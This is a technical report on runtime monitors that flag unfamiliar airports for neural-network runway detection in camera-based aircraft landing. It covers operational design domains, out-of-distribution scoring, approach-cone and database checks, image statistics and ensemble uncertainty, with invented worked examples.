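# Detecting Unfamiliar Airports at Runtime in Learned Landing Perception

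## Camera-based landing and what makes an airport unfamiliar

Vision-based landing uses a camera and image-processing software to work out where an aircraft is relative to the runway during an approach. In most recent designs, a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, finds the runway in each camera image. This landing network learns from images of a limited number of airports, but an aircraft in service may fly to many more. A runtime monitor runs beside the landing network during the flight and accepts or rejects the network's input or output. This report covers monitors meant to raise an alarm when the scene ahead differs from the training images.

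The choice of airport strongly affects how well these networks perform. For the 2021 study *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues at the aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden trained runway detectors on 8,000 simulated images of approaches to Lisbon, then varied one condition at a time. Changes in clouds, time of day and the aircraft's attitude (its pitch, roll and yaw) reduced accuracy somewhat. Switching to Paris-Orly lowered it far more, and at Hamad International in Qatar it fell to a fraction of the Lisbon figure. They concluded that airport location was the most critical parameter to vary in a runway dataset. However, training on a single airport is an extreme case, and the simulated weather included no fog or rain, so the finding that location matters more than weather holds only for fairly mild weather.

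### From image to pose

Airliners can already land themselves by following radio signals from an instrument landing system on the ground. The equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and according to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), such landings also reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle per hour. A camera could take over some of this work or serve as a backup. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes vision as redundancy for approaches on which satellite navigation or the instrument landing system is degraded or unavailable.

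*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage system that estimates an aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway, from a single image taken by a nose camera a few kilometres out. First, an object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box with a margin. A second network then marks the runway's four corners in the crop. The last stage calculates the pose from the corners. The design comes from the company Daedalean, whose work Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021).

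That last stage involves no learning. It needs the real-world coordinates of the corners, which the system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) stores in advance. Two matrices describe how a camera turns a point on the ground into a pixel. The extrinsic matrix converts the point to coordinates centred on the camera, and depends on the aircraft's position and orientation. The intrinsic matrix projects the result onto the image, and depends on the lens and the sensor. Together, they can be used to calculate where the corners should appear for any given pose. The pose stage solves the reverse problem, known as Perspective-n-Point, by finding the pose at which the calculated corners match the detected ones. A pose has six unknowns and each corner supplies two equations, so at least three corners are needed, and a fourth settles the remaining ambiguity.

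This arrangement has too few corners to work with close to the ground, because the two nearest ones leave the frame. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) therefore trained a network at Airbus to predict the runway's edges and centreline as well, since part of an edge usually stays in view. Only 77.7% of their test images showed three or more corners, but all showed three or more lines. The network accurately located at least three features in 71.3% of images with corners alone, and in 99.3% with corners and lines. They did not measure whether the extra lines improve the pose estimate.

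A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. Zouzou, Ducoffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the crop has to contain the whole runway and still be tight, or the corners will be wrong and so will the pose. An airport can be "unseen" by the landing network, meaning that the training data contains no images of it, even when the aircraft's navigation database holds its exact runway coordinates.

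### The public images

Most experiments on this problem use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset that Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all rendered with Google Earth Studio, which produces views from satellite imagery. Its test set has about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, and 103 real frames from landing videos. Testing on LARD therefore means testing on unseen airports by default. The number of airports is a better measure of the training set's variety of places than the number of images, because several hundred pictures of one runway add many viewing angles but only one place.

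*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to around 110,000 images of 260 busy airports, many with several runways. It rendered the same approaches with five tools, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators, and split the airports roughly in half between training and testing, with no location in both. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four tools. Any monitor tested across sources could therefore be responding to the rendering software rather than the location.

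Fritsch and colleagues trained on 6,730 real photographs from 95 airports and reserved ten more airports for testing, but the dataset is proprietary.

### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Engineers state in advance where a system should work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this statement the operational design domain, or ODD: the operating conditions under which an AI component "is specifically designed to function as intended". For runway detection on LARD, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use four conditions:

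- The runway carries distinctive markings, such as the centreline and the "piano", a row of stripes near its start.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone runs from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08, at a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline to either side, with further limits on pitch, roll and yaw.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
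- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather.

None of these conditions specifies a particular airport. Cappi and colleagues describe the resulting image domain as the infinite set of all pictures one could take while landing on an extremely large set of runways.

Dario and colleagues represent the ODD as a region in the space of all possible images, with two smaller regions inside it. The first is the training distribution, the population of images from which the training data came. Images from outside it are out-of-distribution (OOD). The second is the model scope, the set of images on which this particular network gives an acceptable answer. Images outside it are out-of-model-scope (OMS). The two smaller regions only partly overlap. The network has generalised when it gives the right answer on an OOD image, but it can also give a wrong answer on an image from the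 training distribution, and no novelty check, however good, will catch that error.

A landing at a new airport with standard markings, on a clear day and with a normal descent, satisfies every condition of the ODD. The airport may still resemble nothing in the training data, because 16 airports are a small sample of the world's runways. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw a similar diagram and shade this zone grey to mark cases that are inside the ODD but not adequately covered by the model because data is lacking. Their example is a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for European roads would be outside the ODD.

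This picture has two difficulties. First, Dario and colleagues put the training distribution inside the ODD because developers normally collect data to match it, but when they checked LARD's training images against the approach cone, only 64% lay inside. They discarded the rest before training. Second, nobody can observe the training distribution directly, so whether a new airport falls inside it depends on how the distribution is defined. Every new airport is outside if the distribution covers only approaches to the 16 training airports, but an ordinary new airport is inside if it covers approaches to airports of the sort sampled. Researchers commonly assume that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, which would make LARD's 40 new airports in-distribution even though none of them contributed a training image.

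### Neither a new look nor a new kind of object

Research on OOD detection usually sorts changes in the data into covariate shifts, where the same content looks different, and semantic shifts, where the content itself is new. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its example of a covariate shift is a camera system working at night, and its example of a semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a network that has no bicycle category.

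A change of place, or geographic shift, fits the formal definition of covariate shift better than the everyday one. Hodge and colleagues formally define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, while *p(y|x)*, the relation between an input and its correct label, stays constant. A new airport fits that definition well enough, since the rule that links a picture to the true position of the runway's corners is the same in Doha as in Lisbon. It is a poor fit for the everyday sense, in which the appearance of a scene changes but its content doesn't, because the terrain and buildings are different and the runway may be wider or have another surface.

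A new airport is not a semantic shift in the strict sense either. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) ties semantic shift to events such as the appearance of new classes, for which a model should make no prediction. At a new airport the object is still a runway, so a right answer exists, and the landing network may well give it. Some airports would qualify under the broader definition used by Dario and colleagues, which includes new attributes of known classes and unusual combinations of objects. Hodge and colleagues allow that a change of context can produce either kind of shift or both.

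What counts as "content" in an image depends on convention. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) observes that beach and snow are category labels in the image collection ImageNet-21K, while other datasets might treat them as background. For runways, Cappi and colleagues offer a more useful division, based on what a person needs for the task. The primary concepts, which are indispensable, are the runway's four-sided shape, its clear boundary with the surrounding ground, and its main markings. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or parallel taxiways, support a detection but are not necessary. The tertiary concepts, which should have no influence, are the colour of the surrounding vegetation and the presence of buildings, mountains or water.

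Much of what differs between airports is therefore tertiary, and a well-trained landing network would ignore it. The Lisbon detectors evidently relied on something local, though the experiment does not show whether it was in the runway or its surroundings.

### Unseen and unfamiliar

An airport is unseen if the training data contain no images of it. It is unfamiliar if it looks different from the training images. Suppose that a landing network has learned from airports in green, temperate country, photographed in summer:

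- A new airport has a grey asphalt runway between mown fields. It is unseen but familiar.
- Another new airport has a pale runway on a strip of reclaimed land, with sea on three sides. It is unseen and unfamiliar.
- One of the training airports looks as it did when the pictures were taken. It is neither.
- The same training airport lies under snow on a clear morning. It is unfamiliar, though the training data hold hundreds of images of it.

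A monitor that works from appearance alone should accept the mown fields and reject both the reclaimed land and the snow. It makes two errors, on the fields and the snow, if the images are labeled by airport, and none if they are labeled by appearance. The error on snow reflects a common weakness of OOD detectors. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods of the time were meant to detect new content but relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily misclassify known content in a new style as new content.

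### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors of this type compute a novelty score for each image, which is higher when the image looks less like the training data. They raise an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. The ten invented images below, sorted by score, illustrate the usual measures.

| Image | Scene | Novelty score | Landing network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | 0.10 | correct |
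| B | familiar | 0.20 | correct |
| C | familiar | 0.30 | correct |
| D | unfamiliar | 0.35 | correct |
| E | familiar | 0.40 | wrong |
| F | unfamiliar | 0.60 | correct |
| G | familiar | 0.65 | correct |
| H | familiar | 0.70 | correct |
| I | unfamiliar | 0.80 | correct |
| J | unfamiliar | 0.90 | wrong |

At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor rejects F, G, H, I and J. If its task is to find unfamiliar scenes, G and H are false alarms and D is a missed detection. Precision, the share of alarms that were warranted, is 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall, the share of unfamiliar scenes that set off an alarm, is 3 of 4, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 would remove both false alarms and raise precision to 1, but recall would drop to 0.50.

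AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the table, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 19 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

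A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. The monitor above rejects a third of familiar scenes. If an aircraft encountered 600 familiar scenes for every four unfamiliar ones, the same monitor would raise 200 false alarms for every three correct ones, and its precision would fall to about 1.5%.

All these figures change if the task is to catch wrong answers instead of unfamiliar scenes, even though the scores stay the same. The landing network fails on E and J. Of these two, only J sets off an alarm at the threshold of 0.50, so precision is 1 in 5 and recall is 1 in 2. The AUROC is 0.75. F and I, which were correct alarms when the task was to detect unfamiliar scenes, now count as false alarms.

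Dario and colleagues decide whether the landing network is wrong by comparing the predicted bounding box with the true one. They measure intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and require at least 0.7, while most applications require only 0.5. They count the whole image as an error if it contains even one false or missing box. Precision and recall also describe the landing network itself, where precision is the share of its predicted boxes that match a real runway and recall is the share of real runways that it finds.

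## Checks on position and simple image statistics

The simplest monitors use no neural network. They compare a few numbers with limits that engineers set before the flight. Some come from the aircraft's navigation sensors, and others from the pixels of the image.

### The approach cone

A position check tests part of the ODD directly. A satellite receiver supplies the aircraft's position, and an inertial unit, built from gyroscopes and accelerometers, supplies its attitude. Software uses the runway's stored coordinates to calculate the aircraft's distance from the near end of the runway, its sideways offset from the extended centreline, and its height. Dividing the offset by the distance gives the tangent of the sideways angle, and dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the descent angle. The monitor rejects the image if any value is outside its range.

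Suppose an aircraft is 2,000 m from the runway, 60 m left of the centreline and 110 m up. Its sideways angle is 1.7 degrees and its descent angle is 3.1 degrees, both within the limits that Dario and colleagues use. If the aircraft is still 110 m up at 1,500 m from the runway, the descent angle is 4.2 degrees and the monitor rejects the image, even if the view is clear.

Research groups draw the cone differently:

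| Quantity | Dario and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues | Balduzzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (nautical miles) | 0.08 to 3 | 0.15 to 3.2 | 0.3 to 2 |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways angle | up to 4° | up to 3° | up to 5° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° | up to 20° |
| Roll | up to 10° | up to 30° far out, 10° close in | up to 30° |
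| Yaw | up to 10° | up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in | up to 30° |

The angles are not directly comparable because they start from different points. Bougacha and colleagues measure the sideways angle from the near end of the runway, while Balduzzi and colleagues measure it from a point 2 km beyond it. At 0.3 nautical miles out, the 3-degree limit allows an offset of 29 m and the 5-degree limit allows 224 m.

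Some evidence suggests that such limits help. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone with a neural network that detects people on a landing site. Over all flights, the network's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51. When they kept only images taken within set limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87. All twelve flights took place at one German airfield, so the improvement came from controlling the viewpoint and doesn't show whether such limits help at new places.

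The landing network can also detect runways from just outside the cone. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways seen from inside the cone, and it still found more than half of the 8,178 test runways seen from a margin just outside it.

Position errors matter most close to the runway. At 280 m from the runway, a limit of 3 degrees leaves less than 15 m on either side of the centreline. Dario and colleagues read the position and attitude from the data files of rendered images, where both are known exactly. A real receiver is less precise. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of 10 m for the satellite positions in their flight tests. When Bougacha and colleagues labelled their data, a shift of a few metres between image sources could move an aircraft out of the cone, so they added tolerance margins, which a monitor in flight would also need.

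The check is harder at airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic according to Bougacha and colleagues. Software has to test the cone of every runway that could be in view. A cone extending 3 degrees to either side is more than 600 m wide at a distance of 6,000 m, so an aircraft can be inside the cones of two parallel runways at once. The ODD of Dario and colleagues excludes this situation.

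### The runway database

A monitor can also use position data to check whether any runway should be in view. The onboard database that Balduzzi and colleagues describe holds each runway's name, the coordinates of both ends, its width and its slope. Given the aircraft's approximate pose, software can calculate where a runway would appear and whether it falls inside the frame. If no runway should be visible, the monitor can reject anything the landing network reports.

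Their prototype made this kind of mistake over Florida in 2021, when it briefly tracked a river with two bridges while cruising between airports. The river and bridges looked like a runway with its two ends marked. The developers had switched off OOD detection for the flights because it was unfinished. A database check might have suppressed the false detection.

The database gives where a runway should appear, but trees or fog may still hide it. Its entries can also be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database that typically misplaced runway corners by a few metres, and by more where maintenance crews had repainted the markings. Errors of that size hardly affect predictions of whether a runway should be in the frame, but they matter more for estimating pose. On one Florida approach, a slightly wrong runway width made the system underestimate its height and its distance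 from the runway.

### Looking up the airport's identity

Once software has identified the runway ahead from the database, it can check the airport's name against a list of airports in the training data. This check needs no image and determines whether the airport is unseen, but not whether it looks unfamiliar.

For a landing network trained on green, temperate airports in summer, the lookup rightly rejects a new airport on reclaimed land. But it also rejects a new airport among mown fields, which resembles the training airports, and accepts a training airport under snow, which the training images don't show.

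The Florida flights show that a system can work well at an airport missing from its training data and fail at one it was trained on. The training data contained no images of Vero Beach airport, where the prototype worked well on five of seven approaches, three of them flown towards a low sun with severe glare. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one. The training data did include four approaches to the runway at Orlando Melbourne, but the system did not detect that runway at all on the last landing there, in near darkness. An identity lookup would have rejected all seven Vero Beach approaches and accepted the failed landing at Melbourne. These are only a few approaches, and the Melbourne landing was well outside the system's stated limits. A check on the height of the sun, which software can calculate from the time and the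 aircraft's position, would have rejected that landing.

Torens and colleagues similarly use position as a substitute for appearance. Their monitor includes a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area of operation, partly because they could assume a uniform background inside it. They note that a model trained on images of people on grass would be poorly prepared for a city. A geofence around the training airports would work like the identity lookup and would also miss changes inside the boundary, such as snow or new construction.

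A database that described each airport could come closer to measuring unfamiliarity. When planning their data collection, Balduzzi and colleagues recorded the surrounding terrain, the runway's width, length and type, and whether parallel runways were in view. If an onboard database held the same fields, a monitor could reject an airport surrounded by sea because no training airport was, and accept the one among mown fields, but it would still miss the snow because none of these fields records it.

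### When satellite navigation fails

If vision serves as a backup for satellite navigation, the cone check will be unavailable on the approaches where the aircraft most needs its camera. Inertial sensors can estimate the aircraft's position from its last known one for a while, but the error grows with time. A false satellite signal is worse than a missing one because it can make the aircraft appear to be inside the cone when it is outside.

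The landing network's own pose estimate cannot fill the gap, because the monitor would then be using the network's output to decide whether to trust the network.

The identity lookup depends less on position data because the pilot or flight plan gives the destination in advance, but it then relies on the aircraft being on the approach to that airport. Checks that use only the image still work without position data.

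### Four numbers from each image

Torens and colleagues interviewed specialists in machine perception and chose four properties that might reveal a poor image. Each is a number from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average value of all pixels in a greyscale copy of the image, divided by the maximum of 255. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed picture.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour. Haze lowers it.
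- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 possible shades of grey. If *p(i)* is the share of pixels with shade *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p(i)* log₂ *p(i)*, which the software divides by its maximum of 8. It stands in for contrast, which has no standard formula.
- The amount of edges is the share of pixels at which brightness changes abruptly. A Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, produces a new image, and every pixel in it with a value of 25 or more counts as an edge.

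The software calculates the four numbers for every training image, then fits a beta distribution to each property. A beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its height at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) (1−*x*)^(*b*−1), and the software fits it by choosing *a* and *b*. Engineers then cut off the extremes at a chosen quantile, such as 1%, because training images there are too rare to justify trust in the network. Dario and colleagues apply the method to runway images and reject an image if any of the four numbers is outside its range.

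Cutting off the ends of the training distributions sets a minimum rate of false alarms. If engineers remove 1% from each end of all four distributions, the check on each property rejects 2% of images like those in the training set. If the properties are independent, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of these images. By comparison, Dario and colleagues' monitor rejected 19% of clean images of unseen runways. Their training set had 6,410 images but only 22 runways. Images of the same runway tend to have similar values, so the tails of the distributions depend on a few runways.

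Checking each property against its own range misses unusual combinations, so Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the training average while accounting for correlations between properties. Suppose brightness and the number of edges have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges has a distance of 6.7, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

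Engineers can also base the limits on the system's requirements. In the system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, the second network, which extracts the runway's geometry, must work on images with brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. A monitor can reject images outside these limits. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the brightness limits correspond to 0.12 and 0.55 in Torens and colleagues' units. Balduzzi and colleagues' limits apply to a small crop around the runway, whereas Dario and colleagues measure the whole image, which is mostly sky and terrain.

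Unlike required limits, fitted limits depend on the training set, so they have some chance of detecting an unfamiliar airport. For example, if every training airport is surrounded by dark green land, images of a pale desert airport may be brighter than the fitted range but still within the required limits.

Torens and colleagues tested the idea on a camera fault by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens for one flight to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge value stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape on, compared with 0.1 or above on the comparison flights. That is a wide gap, but they found it in recorded images of a single airfield, with a fault they had introduced themselves.

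### A clear coast and a hazy field

The invented figures below show how the method can fail at an unfamiliar airport. The ranges come from the same green, temperate training airports. The figures compare a new airport on reclaimed land, in clear weather, with one of the training airports in light haze.

| Property | Accepted range | Unseen coastal airport | Training airport in haze |
|---|---|---|---|
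| Brightness | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Saturation | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Edges | 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The coastal airport passes all four checks because blue water can be as bright and as strongly coloured as grass, and none of the properties measures hue. They don't measure layout either, so randomly rearranging all the pixels would leave brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged. The hazy airport fails three of the checks, even though the landing network was trained on hundreds of pictures of it and may still find the runway.

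Looking up the airport's identity gives the opposite result for both airports. A monitor that raises an alarm when either check fails would reject both, and would also reject every new airport among mown fields.

### What certification can establish

Engineers can read these checks line by line, test them at the edges of each range and explain every rejection. Dario and colleagues point out that rule-based monitors can be verified and certified, and Balduzzi and colleagues build theirs in conventional software. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2024) describes a way to take the rules directly from the ODD document, by exporting a written ODD model as a specification for RTLola, a tool that monitors data streams. RTLola can then check flight logs for ODD violations and, later, monitor for them in flight.

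Torens and colleagues quote an objective from European guidance to monitor whether inputs stay within operational boundaries, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The cone check monitors range, and the fitted curves are a basic attempt to monitor distribution.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) propose a hybrid approach for a network that helps steer an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Conventional parts of the system can follow existing standards such as DO-178, which covers airborne software, while the network needs a separate safety argument. An input filter blocks unsuitable images before they reach the network, but they treat the filter and the network as one component covered by that separate argument. A filter inside such a component may therefore be harder to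 certify than its simple code suggests.

Even under DO-178, the evidence would show that the software rejects an image when its saturation is below 0.15. Inspecting the code cannot establish whether that threshold separates familiar airports from unfamiliar ones, because that depends on the images. Rejecting images also carries a risk. Paul and colleagues list a filtered image as a failure condition because the network then produces no output, and they class the loss of output from all three of the aircraft's cameras as catastrophic.

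## Uncertainty estimates from the landing network

Engineers can design the landing network to estimate how far each of its answers may be from the truth. A monitor can use this estimate as a novelty score and reject the image when the estimate is too large. Unlike position checks and image statistics, this method takes the landing network itself into account.

The uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the image. A runway five kilometres away covers few pixels, and fog may hide its edges, so even a perfect network could not locate its corners exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model or from a lack of training data, and more training images would reduce it. An unfamiliar airport should raise epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty is much easier for a network to learn.

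### How a network learns the size of its errors

Suppose a network predicts the horizontal position of a runway corner and also outputs a standard deviation σ, in pixels. Each training image comes with the true position, so software can calculate the error *r*, but nobody labels the images with a correct uncertainty. The network learns it indirectly, because training minimises a loss that depends on both numbers:

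*r*²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term is large when the error is large and σ is small. The second grows with σ, so always outputting a huge σ does not minimize the loss. For an error of 3 pixels, the loss is 4.5 at σ = 1, falls to its minimum of 1.6 at σ = 3, and rises to 2.3 at σ = 10. If errors are typically 3 pixels on distant runways and 1 pixel on near ones, training pushes σ towards 3 for distant runways and towards 1 for near ones.

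This loss is computed only on the training images, so it doesn't teach the network to give a large σ on kinds of images missing from the training data. At an unfamiliar airport, σ is therefore as much an extrapolation as the corner position. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on LARD with a loss of this type, and its uncertainty estimates matched the actual errors well. They warn that a small σ may accompany a severe error on OOD images, and they separately check the corners against the runway's known shape.

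### Four networks and one variance

A common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. The Daedalean system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe does this for its runway extractor, the second network in the chain. Software triples the size of the detector's bounding box and shrinks the contents to 128 by 128 pixels. The extractor uses this crop to estimate six parameters: the two coordinates of the vanishing point (where the runway's sides would meet), three angles, and the distance in pixels to the near end of the runway. The pose can be calculated from these parameters and the runway's width, which comes from the database.

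The extractor also outputs a covariance matrix, a six-by-six table with the variance of each parameter on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The matrix is symmetric, so 21 numbers define it. The network outputs 21 numbers as a triangular matrix, and software multiplies that matrix by its transpose, which guarantees a valid covariance.

Four extractors process every crop. They share the same architecture, with about 2.25 million weights each, and are trained the same way from different random starting weights. Training pushes all four towards the same answers on the training images but doesn't constrain them to agree on other images, where their answers may differ more.

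Software then treats the four outputs as one distribution, a mixture with equal weights. If network *m* gives a parameter the mean μ*ₘ* and the variance *vₘ*, and μ̄ is the average of the four means, then

total variance = average of *vₘ* + average of (μ*ₘ* − μ̄)²

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the disagreement between the networks, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

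Suppose a parameter's true value is 10 and every network gives it a variance of 0.04. On a familiar runway, the networks' means might be 10.0, 10.2, 9.8 and 10.0. Their average is 10.0, and the squared differences from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0, so the disagreement, which is the mean of these squares, is 0.02. Adding the variance of 0.04 gives a total variance of 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 0.24.

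At an unfamiliar airport, the means might be 12.0, 12.1, 11.9 and 12.0. The disagreement is only 0.005 and the total variance is 0.045, lower than on the familiar runway. But the error is 2.0, more than nine times the standard deviation of 0.21.

The four networks could easily share an error. Suppose that at every training airport the pavement ends at the edge of the runway. All four networks might learn to look for the end of the pavement, and would then misplace the edge at an airport with wide paved shoulders. Different starting weights do not help, because the networks share the same training data, which includes no such airport. Balduzzi and colleagues say that developers must justify the assumption that the networks fail in different ways, and they compare it to the established aviation practice of writing dissimilar versions of the same software.

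### From variance to novelty score

The six parameters have different units, so software first normalises the matrix. It averages each parameter's total variance over the training set and takes the square root, which gives a typical standard deviation σ̄*ᵢ*. It then divides the entry in row *i* and column *j* by σ̄*ᵢ*σ̄*ⱼ*. The novelty score is a norm of the normalised matrix, which measures its overall size. In their test, Balduzzi and colleagues used the 2-norm, which for a covariance matrix is the largest variance in any direction, including directions that combine parameters.

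With one parameter, the score is the total variance divided by its training average. The table uses an assumed average of 0.06 and adds two more invented cases, a familiar runway seen from far away and an unfamiliar airport where the networks disagree. The true value is 10 in every case.

| Scene | Four means | Variance within each network | Disagreement | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
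| Familiar, near | 10.0, 10.2, 9.8, 10.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Familiar, distant | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 8.4 |
| Unfamiliar, answers differ | 9.0, 11.5, 10.5, 13.0 | 0.04 | 2.125 | 2.165 | 36 |
| Unfamiliar, shared error | 12.0, 12.1, 11.9, 12.0 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 5 would catch the airport where the networks disagree, but it would also reject the distant familiar runway. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this side effect and suggest using the disagreement alone. That variant would accept the distant runway, whose large variance comes from within each network, but it would still miss the error that the networks share, as the first score does.

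### What the Daedalean test measured

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the score based on total variance, but not the variant. Their OOD set consisted of false detections from flights, which were crops without a runway that the runway detector had passed along. They compared these with crops from the validation set, all of which contained a runway. The scores of the two groups separated clearly.

A threshold of 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the training scores gave a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964. Recall rises with the threshold, so these figures must count acceptance, not an alarm, as the positive outcome. The monitor therefore accepted 96.4% of the crops with a runway and raised false alarms on the other 3.6%. Of all the crops it accepted, 98.6% had a runway.

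Together with the results at another threshold, these two numbers imply that the monitor rejected at least 90% of false detections at the chosen threshold. At 1.06 times the percentile, recall was 0.991 and precision 0.876, so the monitor accepted about 140 crops without a runway for every 1,000 real runways in the test. The OOD set must therefore have contained at least 140 crops per 1,000 runways. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted only about 14.

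The test placed unseen runways in the comparison group, not the OOD set, because the validation data mixed new approaches to the training runways with approaches to runways absent from the training data. An alarm on an unseen runway therefore counted as a mistake, even though the extractor's errors on such runways were somewhat biased. The test shows that the score can distinguish a runway from something else, but provides no evidence that it can distinguish an unfamiliar runway from a familiar one.

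The mistakes suggest that the score depended strongly on how the runway appeared in the image. The examples of wrongly rejected runways were all hard to see, very distant or very close, like the distant one in the table.

The covariances were also too large. On the validation set, after the developers left out one runway with clearly biased errors, the standard deviation of the actual errors was only 0.51 to 0.73 times the predicted value, depending on the parameter. A single network's estimates fitted the validation errors well, so most of the excess came from disagreement between the four networks. The developers had expected the opposite from such similar networks, and suspected some instability in the models. Overestimates make the pose filter cautious, which is fairly harmless. They are more of a problem for a novelty score, because an unfamiliar airport has to produce noticeably more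 disagreement than familiar ones already do.

The extractor's monitor also depends on the detector. If the detector misses a runway at a new airport, the monitor has no crop to score. Balduzzi and colleagues planned a similar monitor for the detector but did not evaluate one.

### Directions that the training data left open

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and inference. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) instead derives an uncertainty score from a single trained network. Its method, SCOD, relies on the training data constraining some combinations of the network's weights tightly and others hardly at all. If changing the loosely constrained combinations would alter the network's output for a new image, the training data did not determine that output.

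The Fisher information matrix *F*(*x*) measures this sensitivity for an image *x*. For a network with *N* weights, it is an *N* × *N* matrix. If the weights change by a small vector *d*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the network's old and new output distributions is approximately *d*ᵀ*F*(*x*)*d*. For a network that outputs plain numbers, with a fixed variance of 1, *F*(*x*) is *J*ᵀ*J*, where *J* contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight.

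The calculation has three steps:

1. Average *F*(*x*) over the *M* training images to obtain a matrix *F*ᴅ for the whole dataset.
2. Calculate Σ = ½ (*M F*ᴅ + *I*/(2ε²))⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix and ε sets how widely the weights could vary before any training. Σ describes the range of weights that would fit the training data about equally well.
3. For a new image, calculate the score Tr(*F*(*x*)Σ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the average change in the output when the weights vary within that range.

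A toy network with two weights shows the effect. Its output is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *a* is the strength of the runway's painted edge and *b* is the amount of water beside it. All 100 training images have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. With ε = 1, Σ has the value 0.005 for *w*₁, which the images constrain tightly, and 1 for *w*₂, which they do not constrain. A new image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 scores 0.005, and one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 scores 1.005. If ten of the training images had also had *b* = 1, the second image would score only 0.048.

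The toy example also shows a limit of the method. The score does not depend on *w*₂, so if that weight were zero, the monitor would still reject the image even though the water would have no effect on the answer.

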